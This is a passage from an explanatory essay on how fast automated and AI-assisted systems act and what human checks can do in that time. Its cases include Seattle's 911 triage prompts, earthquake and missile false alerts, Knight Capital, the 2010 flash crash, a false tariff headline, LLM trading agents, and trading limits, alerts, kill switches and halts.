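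Reviewers would also need to know which transfers followed a prompt from the AI. Otherwise, when they found a wrong transfer, they couldn't tell whether the AI had influenced it or the dispatcher would have made the same decision alone.

### A death that came before the prompts

The nurse line's best-known case is that of Pamela Hogan, a 71-year-old retiree who called 911 in 2022 and was transferred to the nurse line. She waited more than ten hours for an ambulance, despite calling back several times. She never received care and was later found dead in her apartment. Her estate sued the city and AMR, and AMR settled in the summer of 2026.

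The live prompts began in December 2023, so they played no part in her death. But an AI-generated summary in OECD's *Seattle Fire Department Secretly Uses AI to Triage 911 Calls* (2026), an entry in an AI incident database, lists at least one wrongful death lawsuit among the consequences of Seattle's use of AI. This is apparently the lawsuit filed by the Hogan estate. To find the error, a reader would have to open the news coverage and compare two dates.

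Hogan's case does show how badly a transfer can go under rules that still apply. Bob Kettle, who chairs the city council's public safety committee, pointed out that the city can't know whether her wait was unusual, because it no longer tracks waits like hers.

### The defence, and what the council asked

The department and Corti both say that people make the decisions. Lombard says the dispatcher has final authority and faces no penalty for ignoring a prompt. Corti says its software supports clinical judgment without replacing it, and that the 32% increase was in line with the department's protocols. Scoggins says the city has a limited number of ambulances and fire crews, and that the nurse line exists to keep them available.

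These are reasonable points. If dispatchers had been sending ambulances to callers whom the protocol assigned to a nurse, prompting them to follow it could help patients elsewhere. The published reporting also hasn't identified anyone harmed by a prompt. But the city records so little after a transfer that we would expect to hear of few such cases even if there were many. Following the protocol also doesn't guarantee that a caller was safe without an ambulance. Franziska Roesner, a computer scientist at the University of Washington, told Beekman that it isn't clear whether the system is good or bad, which seems right.

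That uncertainty makes Sayre's plans harder to justify. At the 2025 symposium he said that the department had validated that the system can work, and that the next step was to use it on more serious calls. A rise in transfers shows that dispatchers respond to prompts, but not whether they respond to the right ones, and a wrong decision on a more serious call would do more harm.

When Kettle's committee questioned the department in September 2026, officials said the University of Washington was evaluating the program but gave no details. Councilmember Rob Saka approved of leaving decisions to dispatchers. In KIRO 7's *Humans must be in the loop* (2026), he says that people must remain in the loop "end to end in the journey". Seattle does not meet that standard, because a dispatcher approves the transfer to a nurse but nobody at the city follows the caller to the end.

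Seattle's own 2023 AI policy leaves the same gap. It requires a real person to double-check all AI-generated content, according to KNKX's *Mayor Wilson pumps the brakes on Seattle AI chatbot adoption* (2026). A dispatcher who reads a prompt and agrees with it arguably meets that requirement, regardless of what happens to the caller.

Kettle wants the city to track waits for nurse-ordered ambulances and to consider time limits, as some other cities do. AMR would have to agree, and it signed a new five-year contract in 2025. Tracking would reveal long waits like Hogan's, but not cases in which a nurse wrongly advised a caller to stay at home, because those callers aren't waiting for an ambulance.

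In November, EMS1's *Tech officer* (2026) reported that a Seattle technology officer had warned in a 2019 memo that using AI on medical calls could introduce bias based on accent, disability or race. The department had not addressed the memo when it began using live prompts. Experts have called on the department to suspend the prompts until it completes a public evaluation. The warning about accents was sensible, as language barriers accounted for a good share of the cardiac arrests that the Copenhagen software missed. If Seattle's software misunderstands some groups of callers more often, an overall success rate might not show it.

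### Warnings that leave only seconds

Earthquake early warning leaves no time for even the one extra question a dispatcher can ask. These systems detect earthquakes that have already started rather than predicting them. An earthquake sends out fast, weak waves, which travel through rock at roughly 6 kilometres a second, and slower, more damaging ones at about 3.5. Sensors near the source pick up the fast waves, and software estimates the earthquake's location and size and how strongly the ground will shake in each area. The software then sends a warning over data networks, which are much faster than either wave.

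In a town 70 kilometres from an earthquake's source, the damaging waves arrive after 20 seconds. If detection, calculation and delivery take 8 seconds, people have 12 seconds to get under a table. If a seismologist took another 15 seconds to inspect the signals and approve the warning, it would arrive after the shaking began. At 20 kilometres, the damaging waves arrive in under 6 seconds, so even the automatic warning comes too late.

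ShakeAlert, the US Geological Survey's earthquake warning system on the West Coast, sends warnings without human approval. It relies instead on agreement between several sensors, since a passing lorry may shake one station but is unlikely to shake them all.

This safeguard failed on 4 December 2025, when ShakeAlert warned of a magnitude 5.9 earthquake near Carson City, Nevada, that had not happened. Phones sounded as far away as the San Francisco Bay Area. The US Geological Survey acknowledged that the alert was false, deleted the event from its websites and began investigating the cause.

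People could only correct that warning after it went out, but a system like this can still be worth having. Most people who get a false earthquake warning lose a minute and get a fright. If a real warning comes late, people may not have time to move away from things that could fall on them, such as a bookcase. But false warnings have to stay rare, or people will stop responding to warnings.

### Hawaii's false missile alert

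A person sent the false alert that caused a much greater panic. On 13 January 2018, phones across Hawaii displayed a warning of an incoming ballistic missile. The Federal Communications Commission's report traces the alert to an unannounced drill during a shift change. The recorded message that began the drill included both "exercise" and "this is not a drill", and one officer took it for a real attack. The officer selected the live alert and confirmed it at the software's prompt, which did not require a second person's approval.

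A missile warning leaves minutes rather than seconds to act, so a colleague could have checked this one with little delay. The software's confirmation question could not replace that check because it went to the same mistaken officer and added no new evidence.

The agency knew within minutes that no missile was coming, but it took 38 minutes to send a correction to the same phones. It had not prepared for a false alert, so while people sheltered in bathtubs and storm drains, its staff had to work out what to send and whether they had the authority to send it.

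ShakeAlert's false alert came from ordinary automation, and Hawaii's was a human mistake that poor procedures failed to prevent. Neither involved a language model. They show how errors reach the public when nobody checks a warning, and how long a correction can take, but not how often AI would get a warning wrong.

A chatbot contributed to a false warning in October 2026, after Hurricane Isaias reached the Gulf Coast. A county emergency manager in Alabama used one to make a graphic of where a jet of high winds might threaten the coast, then published it. A meteorologist in the state noticed that the graphic was inaccurate. Grist's *Would you trust an emergency alert written by AI?* tells the story through Laura Myers, an emergency management expert whom the meteorologist called. Most emergency agencies forbid staff to use generative AI, but Myers thinks many use it anyway.

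The manager probably had time to call a forecaster, while the operators of an earthquake warning system never have time for a phone call. But he seems to have lacked the training to see that a convincing map was wrong, or a reason to suspect it.

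## How quickly can automated trading go wrong, and what can a person do in that time?

An earthquake warning system needs several seconds to detect an earthquake and send an alert. Trading programs can place an order in a tiny fraction of that time, and the fastest compete over millionths of a second. Most of these programs are ordinary automation rather than AI, so their failures are evidence of how much people can do when software acts faster than anyone can read, not of how AI errs.

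### From signal to exchange

Suppose the price of a futures contract on the S&P 500, an index of large American companies, jumps in Chicago. Funds elsewhere that track the same index are now slightly too cheap, and whoever buys them before the sellers withdraw their old prices makes a small and fairly safe profit. Aquilina, Budish and O'Neill (2021), in *Quantifying the high-frequency trading "arms race"*, call this latency arbitrage. An order to buy at the old price travels roughly as follows:

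1. The trading firm's computer receives the new price, applies its rules and writes an order stating what to buy, how much of it and at what price.
2. The order reaches one of the exchange's gateways, which checks that the message is valid, runs automated risk checks and translates it for the exchange's main computer.
3. A sequencer merges the messages from all the gateways into a single queue for each share or fund.
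4. The matching engine takes the messages one at a time. It trades each new order against one already waiting, adds it to the waiting orders or cancels it.
5. The exchange tells the traders involved what happened and publishes the new prices, which other programs read as their next signal.

If the order comes from a broker's customer, it first passes through the broker's own software, which may split it into many smaller ones.

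Aquilina and colleagues obtained every message that traders exchanged with the London Stock Exchange about 350 large companies over 43 trading days in 2015. In the average FTSE 100 share, traders raced for the same price about once a minute, and the winner most often beat the first loser by 5 to 10 microseconds (millionths of a second). A person takes about a quarter of a second to press a button when a light comes on, which is 25,000 times as long as a 10-microsecond margin. Checking takes longer. The Copenhagen dispatchers, already on the phone to the caller, took about 20 seconds to recognise a cardiac arrest after an alert.

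Only about 22% of trading volume in FTSE 100 shares took place in these races, so most trades could have been delayed briefly without harm. But there were far too many orders for people to approve. The data contain about 2.2 billion messages, and each action by a trader produces at least two, one to the exchange and one back. Traders therefore took at most 1.1 billion actions, or about 840 a second while the market was open. If each check took ten seconds, checking them all would have taken about 8,400 people working without a break.

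People can still approve a trading plan. A fund manager can take a day to decide whether to sell a million shares, and someone who trades once a week can check every order. But the manager can't approve each of the thousands of small orders that software then sends to carry out the plan. At most, a person can supervise these orders live, by watching a summary of trades already made and stopping the next ones. They usually can't reverse the trades already made.

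### Knight Capital, 1 August 2012

Knight Capital was a broker that handled about a tenth of all trading in American shares. The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) investigated the firm's trading errors of 1 August 2012, and its order, *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), explains what went wrong.

Knight used a program called SMARS to split customers' orders into smaller ones and send them to exchanges. Knight had written new code for SMARS so that customers could join a New York Stock Exchange scheme starting that day. The new code reused a flag (a yes-or-no setting) that had once switched on an old function called Power Peg, which Knight had stopped using in 2003 but never deleted. Power Peg originally counted the shares it traded and stopped when it had filled the customer's order. In 2005 Knight moved the counter to another part of the program and did not retest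 Power Peg. After that, Power Peg, if switched on, would keep sending orders even after the customer's order had been filled.

Knight began installing the new code on 27 July. A technician copied it to seven of the eight SMARS servers but missed the eighth, which still had Power Peg on it. Nobody reviewed the installation, and Knight had no written procedure requiring a review. A colleague could have compared the eight servers without time pressure before the scheme started.

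Knight had another chance to catch the fault on the morning itself. Between 8:01 and the market's opening at 9:30, a Knight system sent staff 97 automated emails that mentioned SMARS and an error described as "Power Peg disabled". Knight had not designed these messages as alerts, and staff generally didn't read them. Someone who opened the first email immediately would have had 89 minutes to find the fault before it lost the firm money, but would still have needed to know, or find out, why a function that Knight had abandoned nine years earlier was producing errors.

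When the market opened, the seven updated servers handled orders correctly. The eighth received 212 customer orders and began sending smaller orders without stopping. Over about 45 minutes, SMARS made 4 million trades in 154 stocks, or nearly 1,500 a second. Knight ended up with about $3.5 billion of shares it didn't want, and it had sold about $3.15 billion of other shares that it would have to buy back. It lost more than $460 million:

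$$\frac{\$460\text{ million}}{45\text{ minutes}} \approx \$10.2\text{ million per minute},$$

or about $170,000 a second. This is an average. The final loss depended partly on the prices Knight got when it unwound these positions, so the true cost of any particular minute is unknown.

Knight's senior staff seem to have noticed the problem early in the 45 minutes. When the market opened, they saw large positions building up in an account that held trades the software couldn't match to a customer's order. Knight had set a $2 million limit on that account. If the unwanted positions grew at an even rate, they would have passed the limit in under a second. But the limit didn't block orders, and the monitoring screen didn't display it, so viewers had to remember it.

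Diagnosing the fault was much harder. The account mixed positions from several sources, so staff couldn't quickly tell where they had come from, and the monitoring tool lagged and gave inaccurate reports when trading was heavy. The technology team tried to find the fault while SMARS kept trading. In one attempted repair, they removed the new code from the seven servers where it worked. They presumably suspected it because Knight had only just started using it. But removing it left the old Power Peg code to handle new orders on those servers too, which spread the fault from one server to all eight.

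Knight could have stopped the orders by disconnecting SMARS without knowing which server was faulty or why, but it had no procedure for when staff should do this. Disconnecting would have disrupted service to customers who relied on SMARS, which normally handled 1% or more of all trading in American shares. At the average rate of loss, disconnecting after five minutes would have limited the total to about $51 million, and each further minute of investigation added about $10 million. The SEC doesn't give separate times for diagnosing and stopping, or say how much of the loss followed the failed repair.

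The orders also moved prices for other traders. In 37 stocks, Knight accounted for more than half of the trading volume during the 45 minutes, and the price moved by over 10%. The SEC (2013) announced that Knight had agreed to pay $12 million to settle the case, without admitting or denying the findings. The SEC describes no machine learning in SMARS. The orders came from old code that people had accidentally left able to run.

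### The crash of 6 May 2010

Knight could have ended the trouble by disconnecting one program. Two years earlier, on 6 May 2010, many firms' programs interacted in a crash that no single firm could stop. American share indices had already fallen more than 4% that day when they dropped another 5% to 6% within minutes and then recovered almost as fast. The SEC's *May 6, 2010 Market Event Findings*, written jointly with the futures regulator, the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), reconstructs the afternoon.

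At 2:32 p.m., a mutual fund company began selling 75,000 E-Mini contracts, which are futures on the S&P 500, worth about $4.1 billion. It used a program set to sell at 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, whatever the price. High-frequency traders, firms whose programs buy and sell within fractions of a second, bought many of the contracts and soon began reselling them, often to each other. This raised the volume, so the fund's program sold faster, although the extra volume did not mean that more people wanted to own the contracts. The program finished in about 20 minutes. An earlier sale of the same size by the same company, which combined manual trading with programs that took account of price and time, had taken more than five hours.

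The E-Mini's price fell about 3% in the four minutes before 2:45. It then fell another 1.7% in 15 seconds, during which high-frequency traders traded more than 27,000 contracts but bought only about 200 more than they sold. At 2:45:28 an automatic control at the futures exchange paused trading in the contract for five seconds. When trading resumed, the price steadied and then began to rise.

In five seconds, a person can press a button but can't work out why a market is collapsing. CME Group (2010), which runs the exchange, says the pause let traders enter, change or cancel orders, which brought in buyers and led to the recovery. Some of those traders may have been people already watching the price, but programs could do far more in that time. CME Group has an interest in crediting its own safeguard, and a single crash can't show what would have happened without the pause. Still, the timing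 of the recovery fits CME Group's account, and the joint report also finds that selling pressure eased and buying interest grew during the pause.

The disruption was worse for individual shares. When prices moved too far, many firms' programs automatically stopped trading so that people could assess the situation. As more firms withdrew, so few ordinary offers remained that some shares traded at a cent and others at $100,000. These prices came from "stub quotes", offers so far from the market price that nobody expects to trade at them. Stopping to check protects an individual firm, but the market may have no buyers left if many firms do it at once.

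Researchers still disagree about the cause. The joint report gives the fund's sale a central role, but the fund's program was set to make only 9% of the trades, so an explanation also has to cover what other traders were doing. In *The Flash Crash*, Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues conclude that high-frequency traders didn't trigger the crash but made it worse by how they responded to heavy selling. Easley, López de Prado and O'Hara argued in 2011 that the trouble had been building for hours, as firms that normally stand ready to buy and sell kept losing money to better-informed traders until they withdrew. As evidence, they cited a measure of one-sided trading that they said had given advance warning. Andersen and Bondarenko recalculated the measure in 2014 and found that it peaked after the crash.

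In 2015 American authorities accused Navinder Singh Sarao, who traded from London, of contributing to the crash by placing large sell orders that he meant to cancel. In 2016 he pleaded guilty to this practice, known as spoofing, but his plea doesn't establish how much his orders affected the market that afternoon.

A person watching the fund's selling program could have slowed the crash if that sale was the main cause, but stopping the program might have helped much less if buyers had already been withdrawing for hours. Nobody could have determined the cause during the crash. Even with full access to the trading records, the regulators took almost five months to publish their explanation.

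The fund's program followed a fixed rule. Some of the high-frequency firms may have used machine learning to predict prices, but the regulators' explanation doesn't depend on whether they did.

### The false report of a tariff pause, 7 April 2025

The Knight and 2010 failures arose within the trading itself, but traders can also act on false information from outside, which is closer to the problem of checking an AI output. By the morning of 7 April 2025, new American tariffs had been driving share prices down for days. At about 8:30, Fox News asked Kevin Hassett, an economic adviser to President Trump, whether the president would consider pausing the tariffs for 90 days. Hassett answered that the president would decide. Less than two hours later, a false headline was circulating that Hassett had said Trump was considering the pause.

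The timeline below comes mainly from *Trump official didn't confirm a tariff pause* (Czopek, 2025). The times for CNBC's banner and the Reuters story come from Wealth Professional's *Fake headline sends Wall Street into US$2.4 trillion whiplash*.

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 10:09 | Share prices start to climb |
| 10:11 | A small account on X posts the headline, the earliest post anyone has found |
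| 10:13 | An account with 850,000 followers repeats it |
| 10:14 | ForexLive, a market news site, warns that the source is unclear |
| By 10:18 | CNBC shows the headline in an on-screen banner |
| 10:20 | Reuters reports it, citing CNBC |
| 10:33 | CNBC reports a denial from the White House press secretary |
| By 10:38 | A White House account on X also denies it |

Shares swung by $2.4 trillion between 10:08 and 10:18, according to Dow Jones figures in Alabama Public Radio's *How a false X post about pausing tariffs led to multitrillion-dollar market* (2025). The first reported denial of the post came 15 minutes after that period ended, and 24 minutes after prices started to climb.

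A trader could have watched the Fox interview in a minute or two and found that Hassett had not said what the headline claimed. But only the White House could rule out a later remark to somebody else, and by the time it answered, a trader who had waited would have missed the entire rise. If the headline had been true, waiting would have been expensive. Kate Starbird, who studies disinformation at the University of Washington, told NPR that verification is slow partly because it is often hard to find where a claim began.

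Several people mistakenly thought they had confirmation. The owner of the larger X account saw the headline, saw the market rising and concluded that the headline was credible. But the market was probably rising because other traders had seen the same headline, so the rise wasn't independent evidence. CNBC staff were still trying to verify the report when an employee, wrongly believing they had done so, put it on the screen. Reuters then relied on CNBC. By 10:20 the claim had appeared in three places, none of which had a source for it.

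It isn't clear what part automated traders played. NBC News says that investors "instantly digested" the headline and that many of them use software that scans text for signals to buy or sell. This is plausible, since such software is common and prices moved very quickly, but NBC News cites no trading records. Prices began climbing two minutes before the earliest known post on X, so software reading that post can't have started the rise. The account behind the post later claimed that trading desks had been circulating the headline since 10:09. Programs may have picked it up from a private news feed, or people may have traded on it first.

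Some news-scanning software uses machine learning, including language models. Nobody has shown publicly that any of the software involved in this case did, or that an AI system wrote the headline.

Two days later, Trump did announce a 90-day pause on some of the tariffs. Someone who bought on the false headline and held on may have made money, but they had no way to check that morning whether they would.

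### Trading agents built on language models

People can now connect a language model to a trading account and let it buy and sell. Robinhood, Public, SoFi, Coinbase and Webull all introduced AI trading agents for ordinary customers in 2026, according to Finder's *What happens to your money*. Some of these agents have probably lost money through mistakes, but well-documented cases are hard to find.

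The Los Angeles Times' *AI day traders seemed like the future. Then the losses started* (2026) follows Jake Nesler, a software engineer who taught Anthropic's Claude his approach to trading and gave it $100,000 in simulated money. In its first week, the agent sensibly stayed out of a surge in Nvidia's shares, then lost money on a string of speculative trades. Nesler had repeatedly pushed it towards riskier trades because it kept choosing safe, well-known companies. Over 30 days it gained about 7%, compared with about 4.5% for the S&P 500. One month of results from one agent is too little to judge its skill.

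The best-known loss of real assets came from a mistaken transfer rather than a trade. In February 2026 an OpenAI employee, Nik Pash, gave an agent called Lobstar Wilde $50,000 in cryptocurrency and told it to make no mistakes. Within three days, somebody on X asked it for a small sum to treat an uncle's tetanus. The agent tried to send 52,439 tokens of a cryptocurrency named after it but sent more than 52 million, its entire holding, according to SMARTmania's *Šílená chyba umělé inteligence. Robot uvěřil vtipu a během sekundy rozdal miliony*, and nobody could reverse the transfer.

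The size of this loss is uncertain. Finance.ua's *ИИ-бот случайно перевел незнакомцу $250 тыс. в крипте* reports that the agent valued the tokens at about $250,000, but the recipient got only about $40,000 because few people wanted to buy them. Accounts of the cause also differ. Finder says the agent misread an instruction in plain language, while Finance.ua says it misinterpreted the software interface it was using.

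Lobstar Wilde sent about a thousand times the intended amount. A person shown the two numbers side by side would almost certainly have noticed. The transfer was a gift, so an hour's delay would not have harmed the sender. Pash could have required his approval for every transfer to a stranger, whereas Knight's staff had no time to approve each trade at 1,500 trades a second.

The shortage of documented losses doesn't show that such losses are rare. A customer whose agent buys the wrong share may never tell anyone, and may not know whether the agent made an error or a bad bet. Large institutions may also not be using these agents much yet. CNA's *I built an AI trading platform in six days. That's terrifying*, a commentary by a hydrologist with no trading experience, cites an April 2026 assessment by the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee. The committee found that the financial system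 had not yet adopted generative or agentic AI in a way that would threaten the whole system, but that the risks were likely to grow, perhaps rapidly.

For now the risk falls mostly on individual customers. Finder compared the platforms' published terms and found that each makes the customer responsible for what an agent does. Public has customers approve an agent before it starts trading, which lets them examine its instructions but not the orders it will later send. Robinhood notifies customers of every trade after it happens, so the price may already have moved even if a customer reads the notification at once.

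## What stands in for a human check in automated trading?

People cannot approve each order when software sends a thousand a second, but they can decide in advance which orders to block and when the software must stop. Five kinds of control may apply to a bad order, roughly in this sequence: tests before the program goes live, limits that block the order, alerts to staff, a kill switch that cancels open orders and prevents new ones, and a halt by the exchange. Regulators wrote most of the rules for ordinary automation, but the rules also cover AI because they apply to the orders that software sends, regardless of how the software generates them.

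### Testing before release

A test checks whether a program does what its designers intended, usually by running it on past or simulated prices. It can take days or weeks without delaying any trades, so people have time to study the results carefully and postpone the launch if something looks wrong.

The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/589* (2017) sets out the EU's rules, with separate articles on testing methods, stress tests, material changes and a yearly self-assessment. Britain kept the regulation after leaving the EU. Article 5, which the UK's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) publishes in *Chapter II Resilience of Trading Systems* (2017), requires a firm to set out how it develops and tests a trading algorithm before first using or substantially updating it.

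American brokers also have to test the controls around their programs. According to FINRA's *Market Access Rule*, guidance from the body that oversees US brokers, the chief executive bases a yearly certification on these periodic tests. People who design or significantly modify trading algorithms at these firms must register.

A test covers only the situations somebody thought to include. The bank Citigroup, whose 2022 trading error appears below, tested its trading systems one at a time and never tested how an order would pass through all of them. A program that works well alone may also work badly alongside other firms' programs, as in the crash of May 2010, and no firm can test its software against everything its competitors run. A program that keeps learning from new prices after its launch may soon differ from the version the firm tested.

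### Limits on price, size and total exposure

The main American rule on limits is Rule 15c3-5, known as the Market Access Rule. Before it took effect, some brokers let customers send orders straight to an exchange under the broker's name with no checks, which traders called "naked" access. The broker was legally responsible for these orders but might not know about them. The SEC's *Risk Management Controls for Brokers or Dealers With Market Access* (2010) ended this practice and gave brokers until July 2011 to comply.

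Under the rule's text, *§ 240.15c3–5* of the Code of Federal Regulations (2011), a broker's controls must reject:

- orders that would take a customer, or the broker itself, past a preset credit or capital threshold
- orders outside set limits on price or size, whether the limit applies to each order or to a short period
- orders that look like duplicates.

The broker must control these financial limits itself, so it can't rely on a customer's promise to be careful. Software checks orders against them by comparing a few numbers, which takes almost no time, and a rejected order never reaches the exchange.

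People still have to choose the thresholds, because the rule requires "appropriate" ones but doesn't specify them. Limits block genuine trades if they are too low and almost nothing if they are too high. Staff have time to think about where to set them, and the rule requires a review of the controls at least once a year. Staff also receive immediate reports of completed trades, but by then a bad order has already traded.

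### One large order and many small ones

Suppose a broker sets three limits for a customer's program. No order may exceed $1 million, no order's price may be more than 5% from the market price, and the program may buy no more than $50 million of shares in total. The program is meant to buy 300 shares at $20 each, an order worth $6,000.

If a fault makes it order 300,000 shares instead, the order is worth $6 million. The size limit blocks the order, and someone can investigate without hurrying.

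Now suppose the program gets the size right but keeps repeating the order, 1,000 times a second. Each order is at the market price and uses less than 1% of the size limit, so only the cap on total purchases can stop it. If every order trades, the program reaches that cap after

$$\frac{\$50\text{ million}}{1{,}000 \times \$6{,}000\text{ per second}} \approx 8.3\text{ seconds}.$$

The customer then owns $50 million of shares, nearly all of them unwanted, but the result would be much worse without the cap. The SEC calculated that, at the same order size and speed, a two-minute delay in noticing such a fault could produce 120,000 orders worth $720 million.

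The broker could stop the program sooner by limiting identical orders to 100 a second. The program would reach that limit after a tenth of a second, when it had bought $600,000 of shares. But some customers trade legitimately at high speed, so the broker would have to set their limits higher.

A cap can also fail to stop a loss, depending on what it limits. Suppose the program repeatedly buys 300 shares and sells them for two cents a share less. It loses $6 on each pair of orders, or $180,000 a minute at 500 pairs a second, while the customer never holds more than 300 shares. A cap on shares held would not stop this, but a cap on losses or total trading would.

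None of these limits can detect an order that is plausible but wrong. A program that traded on the false tariff headline of April 2025 could have bought ordinary amounts at market prices and stayed within all of the limits, which would only have capped how much it bought.

### Citigroup's 711 warnings

The Market Access Rule requires hard blocks, which reject bad orders outright and cannot be overridden by anyone at the trading desk. Many firms also use soft warnings, which a trader can dismiss. An error at Citigroup on 2 May 2022 tested both on the same set of orders. The error was human and the software was ordinary automation, so the case is evidence about warnings and not about how AI errs.

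The FCA's *Final Notice* (2024) describes how a trader in London who wanted to sell $58 million of European shares typed 58 million into the box for the number of units of a share index instead of the box for their value. Each unit was worth thousands of dollars, so the software created orders to sell $444 billion of shares in 349 companies.

The trader checked the size before continuing. One field on the screen normally showed the value of the orders, but its price data was missing that morning, and the software instead multiplied the number of units the trader had typed by −1. The field showed −58,000,000, which seemed to confirm the order because the trader expected that figure for a sale. Other fields on the same screen showed the correct total.

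A window then opened showing 711 warnings, with only the first 18 visible without scrolling. According to the Prudential Regulation Authority's *Final Notice* (2024), 65 of the 711 concerned hard blocks and the other 646 were soft warnings. Reading them all at one a second would have taken almost 12 minutes. The trader could cancel everything or override all the soft warnings with one click, and overrode them without scrolling down. One soft warning was meant for baskets worth more than $100 million in total, but it showed no total because of the missing data.

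A final window showed that the remaining orders were worth about $196 billion. The trader clicked "OK".

| What happened to the orders | Number of orders | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Hard blocks stopped them at order entry | 58 | $248bn |
| The trading system did not accept them | 7 | $7bn |
| The trading system suspended them after they began trading | 242 | $163bn |
| They could still trade until the trader cancelled them | 42 | $24.6bn |

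The hard blocks immediately stopped more than half of the total value, while the soft warnings stopped nothing. But the hard blocks applied only to individual orders above $2 billion or 200 million shares, and no block applied to the basket as a whole. Citigroup's New York desk had used a basket-level block since 2013. The FCA concludes that one in London would have cancelled every order, and Citigroup added one with a $4 billion limit 11 days after the error.

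A $4 billion block would still let through an order 68 times as large as the trader intended. If the trader had typed an extra zero and ordered $580 million, only soft warnings could have caught it. Lowering the hard block to $100 million would catch that mistake, but it would also stop any genuine sale above that size until somebody else approved it. This gives firms a reason to keep soft warnings for orders that are unusual but possibly right.

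A single warning about the total might have worked better than 711 warnings about its parts. One reason for doubt is that the final window did show a total, which was more than 3,000 times what the trader intended. But by then the trader had seen what looked like the right number and dismissed hundreds of warnings, so we can't tell whether a clear first warning would have worked.

Citigroup sold $1.4 billion of shares before the trader cancelled the rest, and lost $48 million. An index of European shares outside Britain fell to just over 4% below its previous close within five minutes of the first sales. The FCA fined the bank £27,766,200 and the Prudential Regulation Authority fined it £33,880,000, each after a 30% discount for settling.

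### Alerts within five seconds

If an order passes the limits, staff may still learn of it from an alert. Alerts flag unusual activity, such as a very large order or a program that has sent too many messages. The European regulation requires a firm's monitoring systems to produce alerts within five seconds of the event. The firm must then act "as soon as possible", which may mean withdrawing from the market in an orderly way, but the rule sets no specific deadline.

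In the example of the repeated $6,000 orders, the program sends 1,000 orders a second, so it would have bought $30 million of shares by the time an alert appeared at five seconds. Staff would have about three more seconds to stop it before it reached its $50 million cap. At 10 orders a second, it would have bought only $300,000 after five seconds and would take almost 14 minutes to reach the cap. A person could easily stop it in time, provided the software flagged the orders as unusual.

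An alert is useful only if someone reads it and recognises what it means. At Citigroup, software produced 284 alerts about very large orders in the first six seconds of trading. Because of planned leave, the team that normally watched for them had handed over its work eight minutes before the error. The desk that took over mainly monitored orders from outside clients. When prices fell, its staff phoned other trading desks and read newswires to find the cause, although the alerts about Citigroup's own orders were in their monitoring system.

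A second team monitored trading, but its software filtered out 226 of the 234 alerts about suspended orders. The team emailed the first desk at 09:31, about 20 minutes after the trader cancelled the orders. It got no reply and followed up four hours later.

Another Citigroup control automatically suspended trading in a share once its price had moved a set percentage from its level when the order arrived. Citigroup had raised this limit from 5% to 15% in March 2020, when the pandemic made prices volatile, and had not reviewed it since. On the day of the error, the control suspended eight orders. The FCA found that it would have suspended more if the limit had been 5%.

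### Kill switches

A kill switch can stop trading very quickly once someone presses it, but that person first has to notice the problem and decide that stopping is better than continuing. Firms can also have software trigger the switch, for example when losses reach a set amount, and leave people to decide when trading may resume.

The European regulation has an article on this "kill functionality". The American rule doesn't mention kill switches, but a broker can partly achieve the same effect by rejecting every new order after a customer reaches a cap. The broker would still have to cancel orders already waiting at the exchange.

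At 09:07, 11 minutes after placing the orders, the Citigroup trader checked a separate risk system, expecting to see a position of about $1.1 billion that would gain from rising prices. It showed an $800 million position in the opposite direction, which was growing quickly. The trader found the mistake and, after several attempts, stopped the sale at 09:10:30 by cancelling the orders in the order-entry system. The risk system exposed the mistake that the first check had missed because it measured what the bank had actually traded.

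The trader had those 14 minutes partly because the selling program was slow. It split each order into small pieces to sell over the rest of the day, so it had sold only $1.4 billion of the $189 billion it received. A program set to sell everything at once would have left much less to cancel.

Using a kill switch may also create risks. A firm that buys shares in one market often sells something similar in another to limit its losses if prices fall. If it cancels all its orders between the purchase and the sale, it holds the shares without that protection. Staff who fear this may hesitate, and junior staff may not know whether they are allowed to use the switch. The European regulation therefore requires firms to test whether people with enough authority can reach each other in an emergency, including outside trading hours. In 2012, Knight Capital lost much of the 45 minutes because it had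 no procedure for when to disconnect its program.

### Trading halts

Exchanges can stop trading in a single share or in the whole market when prices move too far. They don't need to know whose order caused the move or whether it was a mistake. A halt gives people time to find out what is happening, cancel their own faulty orders and decide what they are willing to pay.

In the United States, individual shares trade within "limit up-limit down" bands, set above and below their average price over the previous five minutes. For large-company shares (those in the S&P 500 or Russell 1000) that closed above $3 the day before, the bands are 5%. They are 10% for most other shares above $3 and wider for cheaper shares. *Stock Market Circuit Breakers*, a guide for investors, also gives the thresholds for the whole market, which depend on how far the S&P 500 has fallen since the previous day's close.

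| What triggers the halt | How long it lasts |
|---|---|
| Quotes for one share stay at the edge of its band for 15 seconds | 5 minutes |
| S&P 500 falls 7% before 3:25 p.m. | 15 minutes |
| S&P 500 falls 13% before 3:25 p.m. | 15 minutes |
| S&P 500 falls 20% at any time | Rest of the day |

For example, under the LULD Plan, the exchanges' joint agreement on price bands, a large company's share with an average price of $25 can trade between $23.75 and $26.25. If the lowest price any seller will accept drops to $23.75, a 15-second period begins. Trading continues if, within that time, buyers take all the shares on offer at that price or the sellers cancel. Otherwise the exchange pauses trading in the share for five minutes and can extend the pause by another five.

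In 15 seconds, a person cannot find out why a price is falling, but the market usually recovers without a pause. The LULD Operating Committee's *Annual Report for 2025* (2026) counts 97,195 of these 15-second periods in 2025 and 10,763 pauses, which is 11.1% of the number of periods. The shares of the roughly 1,000 largest companies together had fewer than one pause a day.

Five minutes is enough for some kinds of checking. The Citigroup trader cancelled the orders about three and a half minutes after the first sign of trouble. A trader could also read a company's announcement in that time.

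The bands respond to how fast a price moves, so a slow fall can fail to trigger them. Suppose a large company's share loses 1% a minute. Its average price over the previous five minutes is never more than about 3% or 4% above the current price, so the share stays inside its 5% band even though it loses 18% in 20 minutes. The market-wide halts would catch a fall like this because they measure it from the previous day's close. If the whole S&P 500 fell at that rate, trading would stop after a little over seven minutes.

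American exchanges have also had to set rules for overnight trading, when fewer people are trading. Nasdaq and NYSE Arca were due to begin overnight trading on 6 December 2026, according to National Law Review's *23/5 Trading Begins Sunday* (2026). The SEC approved temporary price bands for these hours in *Joint Industry Plan; Order Granting Approval of the Twenty-Seventh Amendment* (2026). The bands are generally set at 20% and stay fixed all night. If a share closes at $50 and last trades at $52 in the evening, it can trade overnight between $40 (20% below $50) and $62.40 (20% above $52).

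When a share reaches an overnight band, the exchange that lists it decides whether to halt trading, for example because traders keep placing orders outside the band. There is no automatic pause, but the software still refuses trades at extreme prices, which gives staff some time to decide. A halt lasts for the rest of the night, so that trading resumes when there are more buyers and sellers. The exchanges will study the first results before proposing permanent rules.

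### Do halts make things worse?

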